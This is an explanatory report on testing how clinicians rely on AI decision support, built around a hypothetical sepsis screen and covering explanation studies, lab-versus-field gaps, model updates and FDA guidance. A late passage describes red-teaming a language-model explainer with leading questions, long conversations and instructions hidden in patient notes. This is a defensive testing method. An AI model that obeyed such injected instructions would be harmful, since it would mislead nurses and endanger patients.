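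The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment measured people's understanding, not whether they caught errors. An explanation can accurately describe a model's bad reason for a prediction. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas because the biased models had used them. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to recognise that the reason makes no medical sense and then distrust the prediction.

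### Why an explanation can persuade

An explanation gives users a reason to accept an output even when it is wrong, because the software usually produces the output first and then gives reasons for it, whether or not it is right. The sepsis panel, for example, lists the readings that raised the estimate most but leaves out those that lowered it. A nurse looking at a false flag would see a high pulse and fast breathing, but not the normal temperature and white cell count that might have made her hesitate.

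Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that the form of an explanation can persuade people as much as its content. The highlighting, bar charts and text explanations all contained the same information. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the 95% interval runs from 2 to 22. Highlighting had no clear effect.

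Participants without AI experience were especially easy to persuade. With text explanations, they switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.1. Those with AI experience switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, a d′ of about 0.4. They were better at telling good advice from bad, but they also rejected nearly half of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. These subgroup results are exploratory and need to be confirmed by another study.

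Some users expect an explanation to do little more than reassure them. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. Asked what they would do after seeing the variables the model had used, one doctor replied, "I think I would trust the application more." If the sepsis panel only increases trust, nurses will accept more wrong flags as well as more right ones.

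### Explanations that users can check

An explanation is more likely to help when it directs the user to evidence. If the panel shows "Blood pressure 85/50, measured at 02:10", the nurse can measure it again and see whether the flag still makes sense. She can do much less with "Overall pattern consistent with sepsis". The experiment with CORA, the medical search system, gave an early indication of this. Doctors nearly always kept their correct diagnosis when they thought none of the system's sources supported its wrong one.

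In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers, not professional fact-checkers, to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could easily check each verdict by clicking to open the two documents behind it. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

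| Type of explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.0 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.0 |

The researchers had expected the uncertainty explanations to reduce over-reliance, but the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The values of d′, calculated from the published percentages, are almost identical. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory. (A doctoral thesis, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.)

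Participants in all three groups relied heavily on the documents, and only three people never opened one. They may have done well enough with the documents that the explanations added little, but this is untested because no group had to work without the documents. As in the scheduling study, people checked less when they were given explanations. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the other groups. Checking less did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and made mismatches easier to see. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

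The conditions were also unusually good for checking. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim and nothing else to do, and the researchers had told them the documents were reasonably reliable. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing more research, whereas a nurse who wants more information about a correct sepsis flag may delay treatment.

### Evidence for and against

An AI can also make its explanations less one-sided by not recommending an answer. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the choice to the user. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the usual design, a single suggestion with a reason.

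In one study, 450 participants reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose the German law that each post appeared to break. One group worked without AI. Each person in the other two groups received correct AI help with one illegal post and deliberately wrong help with another. Participants who saw arguments for and against could still be misled, because the researchers gave the wrong law stronger supporting arguments than the alternatives.

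| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct law chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct law chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point improvement on wrong outputs is one of the largest in this research. The 4.7-point loss on right outputs could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. If both differences are accurate, the balanced design gives better average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The design could still be worth using with a more accurate AI if wrong outputs do much more harm than right ones do good. The study's main accuracy tests compared only the two AI designs, so they do not show whether either was better than reporting without AI.

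The benefit was largest for near misses, in which the AI favoured a wrong but closely related law, such as the one on incitement instead of the one on hate speech. The researchers found no clear sign that it was smaller when the AI favoured a related law that was too broad. It shrank sharply when the AI pointed to an irrelevant law, an obvious error that people were already better at catching. For those errors, the paper's statistical model gives roughly even odds between the two designs. In sepsis detection, a balanced panel might help with a near miss, such as a false flag on a patient with severe dehydration, but it would add little for a healthy patient whose sensor had fallen off.

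Choosing the right law did not improve every later step. Participants' written reasons were no better with the balanced design than with the single suggestion or without AI. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 91.7% of the people who saw arguments for and against chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the balanced design made responses more proportionate. A test of the sepsis screen should therefore record the treatment the nurse starts or requests as well as her final diagnosis.

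### Testing the panel of reasons

Before the test, the maker should write down what the panel is supposed to make nurses do. Mansi and colleagues used their interviews to build a catalogue for this purpose, which links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. For the sepsis panel, the maker might write "The nurse sees that an old blood pressure reading raised the estimate, and measures it again." Observers can record whether this happens, which they couldn't do for "The nurse trusts the system appropriately."

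The maker could then assign nurses at random to one of three versions of the screen:

- One version shows the flag without a panel.
- Another shows the real panel.
- A third shows a panel with an empty reason, such as "The model found signs of sepsis."

If nurses accept more flags with the empty panel than with no panel, the mere presence of a reason is persuading them. If the real panel helps them reject wrong flags and the empty one does not, the information in the real panel is probably responsible. All three groups should see the same right and wrong flags, and the wrong flags should come with the kind of plausible reasons that would accompany the model's real errors.

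This test needs far more people than most explanation studies use. Suppose nurses accept 40% of wrong flags without the panel and each nurse sees one wrong flag. The maker would need about 350 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%, or about 80 in each group for a fall to 20%. With 16 participants, the scheduling study could show that people misread a band, but it was too small to show whether an explanation modestly changes how often they accept wrong advice. The maker should still set a maximum for how many right flags nurses reject in the test.

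### The 2026 guidance on clinical decision support

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether FDA regulates a product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and reissued it on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

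Software must meet four criteria to qualify. Under the fourth, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the maker must intend clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis for the recommendations" so that they do not rely primarily on them. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should give clinicians relevant patient information, including what is unknown, so that they can apply their own judgement.

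FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, the National Law Review reports. This fits the experiments, because people with little time are less likely to check the evidence. The sepsis screen would probably remain a device, because it raises flags automatically and nurses have to respond quickly.

According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, FDA also now more explicitly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation, but this change fits the evidence less well. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, a single suggestion with a reason led more than half of the participants to the wrong answer. The participants were lay people choosing between laws, so clinicians might do better, but Jabbour and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that.

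The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let clinicians do, so it does not require user testing. FDA's guidance can't add that requirement because it is not binding. Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and a transparent interface. A maker could follow that advice and still not know whether clinicians read and understand the basis of a recommendation, or notice when the recommendation is wrong.

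FDA warns in its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices that explanations can mislead users unless the maker has tested them. Software that meets all four criteria falls outside that guidance, partly because its maker intends clinicians to review its reasoning. A hospital that buys such software should therefore ask the maker how often clinicians rejected wrong recommendations, and how often they rejected right ones, with and without the explanation.

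## Do results from a test room hold in daily use?

The figures hospitals receive on how often clinicians rejected wrong AI recommendations usually come from test rooms. Wekenborg and colleagues judged in 2025 that the vast majority of evidence on how people work with AI came from laboratories, and warned that such findings often do not hold in clinical work.

In a typical study from August 2026, *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues tested a screen that advises perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery. Five perfusionists completed 84% of their tasks while thinking aloud. The screen had no AI model behind it, so experts on the research team had written its recommendations by hand. The researchers call this a formative evaluation, which is a good use of five participants. But the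 84% completion rate is weak evidence of how a perfusionist would respond to a wrong recommendation three hours into an operation.

### How a test can mislead in either direction

A mock ward can make the sepsis screen look safer than it is. A nurse who knows she is in a test expects something to go wrong. She watched the training video an hour ago, sees a wrong flag every few minutes, and has nothing else to do. On a real ward, she may have watched the video months ago, gone weeks without seeing a wrong flag, and have time to check the screen only between other jobs.

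A mock ward can also make the screen look more dangerous than it is. The nurse knows that no patient will die, and she may trust the testers not to give her harmful advice, or accept a flag because she thinks they want her to finish the scenario. So the maker can't correct the score by subtracting a few points as a safety margin, because the true score could be higher.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory and at home

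Browser warnings provide the best-measured comparison between test rooms and daily use. In a laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues (2009), 100 people looked up information on websites and saw a certificate warning. Of those using Firefox 3, 55% continued to their bank's website despite the warning. In a separate survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue after such a warning.

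Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more representative group and a slightly newer Firefox, and 80% continued to the bank's website. When asked why, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. The researchers concluded that the laboratory had inflated the results of both studies.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to security warnings on their own computers. Their data came from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share it, and covered 25.4 million warnings of several kinds.

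| Setting | Browser | Warnings that people continued past |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2009 | Firefox 3, bank website | 55% |
| Laboratory, 2011 | Firefox 3.5, bank website | 80% |
| Own computers, 2013 | Firefox, all websites | 33.0% |
| Own computers, 2013 | Chrome, all websites | 70.2% |

For Firefox, the laboratory figures are 22 and 47 percentage points higher than the field figure. Mozilla had kept the warning's layout but rewritten its text, and the new wording may explain part of the difference. The field figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from only 10,976 of the 25.4 million warnings, all shown to people using pre-release versions. In Chrome, pre-release users ignored these warnings slightly more often than ordinary users did, so the figure for ordinary Firefox users may be even lower.

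An earlier experiment suggests that people are more likely to ignore a warning when they face no real consequences. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which 57 people saw a warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. The others were role-playing with invented passwords, so their own accounts were not at risk.

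Chrome users ignored 70.2% of these warnings at home, well within the range that laboratory studies had found for Firefox. Laboratory studies therefore don't always overstate how often people ignore warnings, and a maker can't assume that the gap between laboratory and field for one product will be the same for another.

### Errors that hardly ever happen

Most tests differ from daily use in how often something is wrong, and that difference alone can change how much people notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. People who rarely find a target may stop looking sooner, and may also need more convincing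 that an item is one.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, using invented names. They added the images so slowly that the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study.

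The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the share of cancers. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a clinic also brings interruptions and a queue of other images, so some of the 18-point gap may come from ordinary working conditions. A maker predicting performance on a ward has to allow for both the share of cancers and the working conditions there.

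Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response, which suggests that many of them had answered too fast. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. By contrast, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used millions of trials to show that people are highly prone to error when a target is exceedingly rare. In mammography, for example, one sign of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

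These studies cannot show how large the effect would be for the sepsis screen, because judging a flag involves more than spotting it. They do suggest that letting the nurse reopen a flag she has just dismissed would be an easy improvement. A test could then count how often she reopens one.

### Watching a machine that usually works

People also become worse at noticing a machine's failures when its performance gives them no reason to keep checking. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to monitor automation that sometimes failed. Its reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting failures than the other group.

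When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. A usability test could therefore remove the conditions that cause the problem if the nurse has only the sepsis screen to watch, or if the test ends after 15 minutes.

Choosing experienced participants does not solve this. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that this kind of complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

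### How many errors to plant

The third view adjusts for the model's real error rate, but this works only if nurses respond the same way when errors are rare as they do in the test. The studies of rare targets and reliable automation make that doubtful.

Suppose 10% of nurses in a test fail to examine a patient whose sepsis was missed. If such failures became 2.5 times as common on the ward, as missed cancers did in the clinic, 25% of nurses would fail to examine the patient. The factor of 2.5 comes from people reading X-rays, so a maker shouldn't use it to correct test results. But it does show how much a good result could depend on errors being frequent in the test.

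A test with a high share of planted errors can still show which errors fool nurses and why. If a quarter of the outputs are wrong, each nurse sees enough errors for the testers to compare false flags, missed cases and estimates based on old readings. The maker can then run a second test with a much lower share of errors to estimate how often nurses catch the worst ones.

In the second test, each nurse might see 60 outputs over two hours, with one wrong output near the end, while also answering calls, giving medicines and dealing with other patients. The 59 nurses needed to support a 5% limit on failures would see 3,540 outputs. Testing four nurses with 15 errors each would give about as many scored responses and cost far less, but after the first few errors the nurses would be looking for more.

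One error in 60 may still be more frequent than on the ward. A maker can check whether nurses catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer by giving one group wrong outputs 5% of the time and another group 25% of the time. If each nurse is scored on one wrong output, a test with about 80 nurses in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. If the catch rate is lower in the 5% group, the maker should not use the result from the 25% group to predict what happens on the ward.

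### The Boeing 737 MAX

A test can include the right error but leave out the other problems that occur with it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, conventional (non-AI) flight-control software called MCAS could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It acted when a reading from either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

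The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's assessment of this hazard in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two ranks below "catastrophic". That classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

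Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw a control wheel turning, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose going down. But the testers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and brought up alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

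The pilots on three flights with this fault responded differently:

- On the Lion Air flight before the crash, a different crew switched off the motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely.
- On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully counter the last few.
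- On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them. The aircraft was still out of balance, and flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact.

None of these responses matched Boeing's assumptions, which shows that Boeing had relied on a prediction about pilots that its simulator tests could not support. The three flights don't prove that the extra alerts caused the crashes, because the NTSB was working from preliminary reports and noted that design, training and the pilots' previous experience can all affect such responses.

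The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, had allowed manufacturers to make this kind of assumption without clear instructions on how to account for simultaneous alerts. Of the NTSB's seven recommendations, one would require Boeing to consider how all the alerts that could accompany such a fault might affect the pilots' response, and another asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

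The maker of the sepsis screen could repeat Boeing's mistake by deleting one patient's blood pressure and watching how nurses respond to the banner. On a ward, the reading might disappear because the monitoring network has failed. Every patient's row would then show a banner, the bedside monitors might sound their own alarms, and relatives would ask what was wrong. FDA notes that noise can make it hard to tell one alarm from another. The testers should therefore simulate the network failure, including the banners, alarms and interruptions it could cause.

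### Observation, silent trials and logs

The most direct check is to observe nurses using the finished screen with real patients. Observers might see things that few people planning a mock ward would think to include, such as a nurse muting the tone at the start of every shift, or writing estimates on paper because the nearest computer is always busy.

Observation is much less useful for rare errors. Testers can't ethically hide a real patient's blood pressure or suppress a correct flag, so they have to wait for the model to make an error. If the model misses one case of sepsis in every 200 shifts, they would need to observe about 11,800 shifts to see 59 missed cases. Simulation remains the practical way to study a particular dangerous error, even if the result is less realistic.

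Before switching the screen on, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the model works on live patient data but staff do not see its outputs. The hospital learns how many flags and banners each shift would produce, how many flags would be wrong and which patients the model would miss. It can also record how quickly nurses recognise sepsis without the screen. A silent trial can't show how staff respond to a flag. It helps usability testing mainly because the maker can use its results to build the mock ward.

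Once the screen is in use, its log can record every override and dismissal by thousands of nurses for years, which isn't possible in a test room.

Logs can also record how long people take. Akhawe and Felt found that 47% of Chrome users who continued past a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. A quick click may reflect a sensible judgement, such as recognising a familiar website, but a nurse who dismisses a sepsis flag in one second has not examined the patient.

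The browser data also show three ways in which a log can mislead:

- **Repeated warnings.** Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a website, while Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who turns back from one website but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record that she ignored one warning out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten. If the sepsis banner reappeared every 15 minutes, a nurse who ignored one harmless gap in the data for 12 hours would add 48 dismissals to the log.
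- **Missing cases.** Chrome did not let users continue to some important websites, such as PayPal, so those decisions were not in its figures. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.
- **Changing conditions.** The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users ignored varied from 11.2% to 24.9% from week to week, although the warning stayed the same. One likely reason is that well-known websites sometimes loaded an advertisement from a blocked source, and users did not believe the warning. A rise in dismissals on the ward could likewise come from a batch of faulty sensors.

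A log also contains no click when the model misses a patient. Experts who review the records to judge whether nurses were right should therefore sample patients without a flag as well as patients whose flags nurses accepted or rejected. Some cases will still be uncertain, because early treatment may prevent the signs that would have confirmed a correct flag.

Wekenborg and colleagues propose also measuring the staff, for example by recording heart rate with a smartwatch and asking one or two on-screen questions just after someone uses the AI. Together with the log, these measurements could show whether nurses dismiss more flags when they are stressed. Staff would have to consent, and some may not want their employer to have such data.

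### Test cases planted in live work

Hospitals and other organisations can also plant errors in daily work, where people are tired and busy and do not know which cases are tests. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that screeners who spot the fake item learn immediately that it was a test. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must do more training.

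Planted cases can change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 25 of 250 displays contained a T. In the other, students also saw 50 extra displays and were told after each one whether it had contained a T. For about half of the students, all 50 extra displays contained a T, which raised the overall share from 10% to 25%. Students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays when the extra ones were included.

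Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and mostly applied to targets resembling the planted ones. Practising with false sepsis flags may therefore do little to help nurses notice a missed case.

Researchers disagree about how well this remedy works and whether it increases false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms, whereas Becker and colleagues found no increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image.

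An organisation that only wants to measure normal performance should plant very few cases, as Evans and colleagues did. Planting many may improve performance, but the organisation then has to keep planting them to maintain the gain, and its results no longer show how staff would perform without them.

Planting test cases in routine work also has to be safe for real patients. Evans and colleagues kept the planted mammograms out of official records and told radiologists that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal. The radiologists were reading images hours or days after the scan, so a test case delayed nobody's emergency care. But a planted false sepsis flag could send a nurse away from a patient who needs her. The hospital could reveal the test as soon as she opens the patient's record, but it would then learn only that she responded to the flag, not whether she would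 have recognised it as wrong.

### Which claims need field data

A maker can match the evidence to the claim before paying for either kind of study.

| Claim about the sepsis screen | What a test room can support | What has to come from daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses understand the banner | A comprehension rate, if participants resemble the real staff | A check that new and agency staff understand it too |
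| The banner's colour causes a dangerous misreading | Enough evidence to change the colour | Reports of misreadings that the test missed |
| A new design works better than the old one | A fair comparison under the same conditions | Confirmation that the advantage lasts |
| Nurses catch 90% of wrong flags | The rate under the test's conditions | The rate when errors are rare and nurses are busy |
| Nurses still notice the banner after six months | Very little | Responses from experienced users over time |
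| The screen leads to earlier treatment | Whether it could, in simulated cases | A comparison of similar wards with and without it |

A poor result in a test room can be reason enough to change a screen, even without confirmation from daily use. The two nurses' misreading of the yellow banner was one such result.

Before release, the maker will have field data on the model from the silent trial, but little or none on how nurses respond to the finished screen. Its risk file can still be accurate if the maker states only what the test found, such as "In two-hour simulated shifts with one wrong flag among 60 outputs, 56 of 59 nurses rejected it." The test can't support "Nurses reject wrong flags", because that claim covers every ward that will use the screen. The hospital can also see from the narrower claim which conditions to check after installation.

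## Does the evidence survive a change in the model?

The claim that 56 of 59 nurses rejected a wrong flag should also include the version of the sepsis model used in the test. If the maker retrains the model six months later, the screen will look the same, but nurses will be judging flags from a version that was not tested.

### A better algorithm behind the same screen

FDA's example of a Category 1 submission is software that detects lesions in the gut, updated with an improved detection algorithm but no change to the screen. Fiala and Maiorana presented a two-paragraph sample report for it. One paragraph states that the intended users can operate the device without serious use errors. The other states that the new algorithm leaves the interface, labelling, training, users, uses and settings unchanged, so the company is submitting no new test data.

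This follows from the first view, which usually attributes use errors to the interface. A doctor who could see and understand the lesion marker last year still can, and retesting would delay an improvement that might find more cancers. Fiala and Maiorana explained that FDA also lets makers decide, under their own procedures, when a validation test is necessary.

The example assumes that the labelling stays the same. If the manual gives the algorithm's sensitivity, that figure will probably have to change when the algorithm improves, and the maker then has to ask whether the update affects a critical task. Deciding whether to believe the marker is arguably a critical task, and an algorithm that makes different mistakes could affect it.

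### Users learn where a model fails

Nurses who have used the sepsis screen for months may know things about it that are not in the manual. For example, they may have noticed that it often misjudges patients who have just had surgery, and so examine those patients whatever the estimate. An update can make that knowledge out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the person and the AI perform worse together.

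Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment in which people made a long series of decisions with an AI's help and learned when to trust it. At the 75th round, the researchers updated the AI in a way that broke the pattern participants had learned, and the human-AI teams then performed worse.

Invented figures for 1,000 sepsis estimates show how this can happen. Suppose nurses miss 10% of the model's errors in patients who have had surgery, because they check those patients, but 80% of its errors in other patients.

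| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in patients after surgery | 80 | 10 |
| Errors in other patients | 20 | 50 |
| Total model errors | 100 | 60 |
| Errors that nurses miss | 24 | 41 |

The new model makes 40% fewer errors, but the nurses miss 17 more errors than before. If the nurses had never learned the old pattern and missed 80% of errors in every group, the new model would reduce the missed errors from 80 to 48. The argument therefore depends on how well users know a model's weaknesses. The maker can find this out by asking experienced nurses which patients they double-check.

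Bansal et al. call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. One measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Across three high-stakes classification tasks, standard machine learning methods did not produce compatible updates. Bansal et al. proposed penalising a new model during training for new errors, which may reduce its accuracy somewhat. In the example above, compatibility could be as high as 97% (870 of 900), so the maker also has to look at which patients the new errors affect.

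More recent papers suggest that users adjust slowly. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how team performance drops after an update, then gradually returns to its earlier level as users learn how the new version behaves. It argues that the problem is worst for people who know the old version well and trust it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It cites another in which just telling users about an update helped restore trust after a failure, though restored trust is useful only if the update fixed the problem.

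A model's past behavior also affects how people interpret its wording. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), the same participants relied less on a given expression of confidence from a model that usually sounded confident than from one that usually did not. The paper also describes two studies in which people who had used an overconfident system still made poor decisions about when to rely on it after its confidence had become accurate.

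A retest with newly recruited nurses would miss these effects, because they have no habits to unlearn. The maker should include nurses who have used the old version for months.

### What makers tell users about an update

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA can authorise a maker's future changes to an AI device in advance. The plan lists the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can release those updates without a new submission if it follows the plan. FDA published this guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

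According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the labelling should tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, it should describe the change, the supporting evidence and any effect on inputs or outputs. The maker might provide this information in release notes or a version history.

An appendix to the December 2024 version lists questions for makers to consider when planning. FDA asks whether users will see the version number when they review an output, whether they can opt out of an update, and how a change might require the maker to address clinical usability. It says that not all of these questions will apply to every device.

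One of FDA's examples closely resembles the sepsis screen. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the maker retrains it to reduce false alarms. The update can go ahead under the plan if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The maker also updates the labelling and informs users. The example's numerical criteria cover only the model's performance, not what clinicians do when the alarm sounds. Two models with 90% sensitivity would each miss 100 of 1,000 unstable patients, but these could be different patients.

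A release note about such a change is also a warning, and it can fail at the same steps as the banner. "This version misses more cases in patients taking beta blockers; check these patients even if the estimate is low" is more useful to nurses than "Overall accuracy improved", which gives them nothing to act on. The maker still needs to test whether nurses on the next shift remember the note.

Plans can also allow different changes at different hospitals. An agency nurse could then work with two versions of the sepsis model in one week, whose screens look identical. Displaying a version number would probably not help her much unless she knew how the versions differed.

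### When the system writes each answer anew

Suppose the maker replaces the sepsis panel with a paragraph written by a language model and lets nurses ask follow-up questions. The model may give a different explanation for the same patient each time. Since the maker cannot test every screen a nurse might see, it can test a sample of answers, search for the worst ones, and check whether warnings appear when they should.

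The sample should come from realistic patients and questions, with several runs of each. If the model leaves out the age of an old blood pressure reading in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while 29 runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The nurses in the test should also read different answers. If 60 nurses all read the same five, the test covers only five answers, but it would cover 300 if each nurse read a different five.

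A random sample will probably miss rare, dangerous answers, so testers should also try to provoke them. They might ask a leading question ("His pulse is only high because he's in pain, isn't it?"), continue the conversation for 20 turns, or hide an instruction in the patient's notes. They can then plant the most convincing wrong answers in a test with nurses. That test shows how badly the system can mislead someone, but only the random sample can show how often it is likely to.

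The warning needs separate tests of its wording and its trigger, the rule or model that decides when it appears. Suppose 50 answers are wrong, the warning appears on 30 of them, and nurses act on it 90% of the time. The warning protects patients from 27 of the 50 wrong answers. Perfect wording would raise that to 30. With the existing wording, a better trigger that caught 45 of the wrong answers would raise it to about 40, but a test of the wording alone would give the same 90% score with either trigger.

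The trigger test should also include right answers. If the warning also appeared on 95 of the 950 right answers, only 24% of warnings would be on wrong answers, and nurses might start to ignore the warnings. The maker can run this test on recorded patient data without recruiting nurses, but experts have to judge which answers are wrong.

Some warnings do not need a language model. Ordinary software can insert "Blood pressure 6 hours old. Measure again." whenever a reading is too old. The wording then stays the same when the maker changes the model, so the earlier evidence that nurses understand it is still useful.

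### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

FDA raised many of these problems in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it released on 18 August 2026. FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a statement of what FDA will expect from makers.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first runs from non-directive information, through information that directs action and action under a clinician's supervision, to autonomous action. The second is the potential harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though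 the device only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output. FDA also asks about generalists using tools in place of specialists, and about conversations that begin with general information and gradually become more directive. A device that advises people when to seek care can harm them by sending them too late or unnecessarily.

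The FDA suggests testing devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. The ten proposed benchmark elements include repeated runs, rephrased questions, long conversations, attempts to push the device outside its role, and automation bias. Automation bias is hard to test without users, because a benchmark could detect wording that seems likely to encourage it but not whether a nurse accepts a wrong answer.

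The five proposed forms of clinical confirmation also differ in what they can show about users.

| Method | What it can show about users' decisions |
|---|---|
| Running the device on past patients' data | Nothing directly |
| Shadow deployment, with outputs hidden from care | Nothing directly, as in a silent trial |
| Conversations with trained actors playing patients | How a conversation develops, but not what real patients do next |
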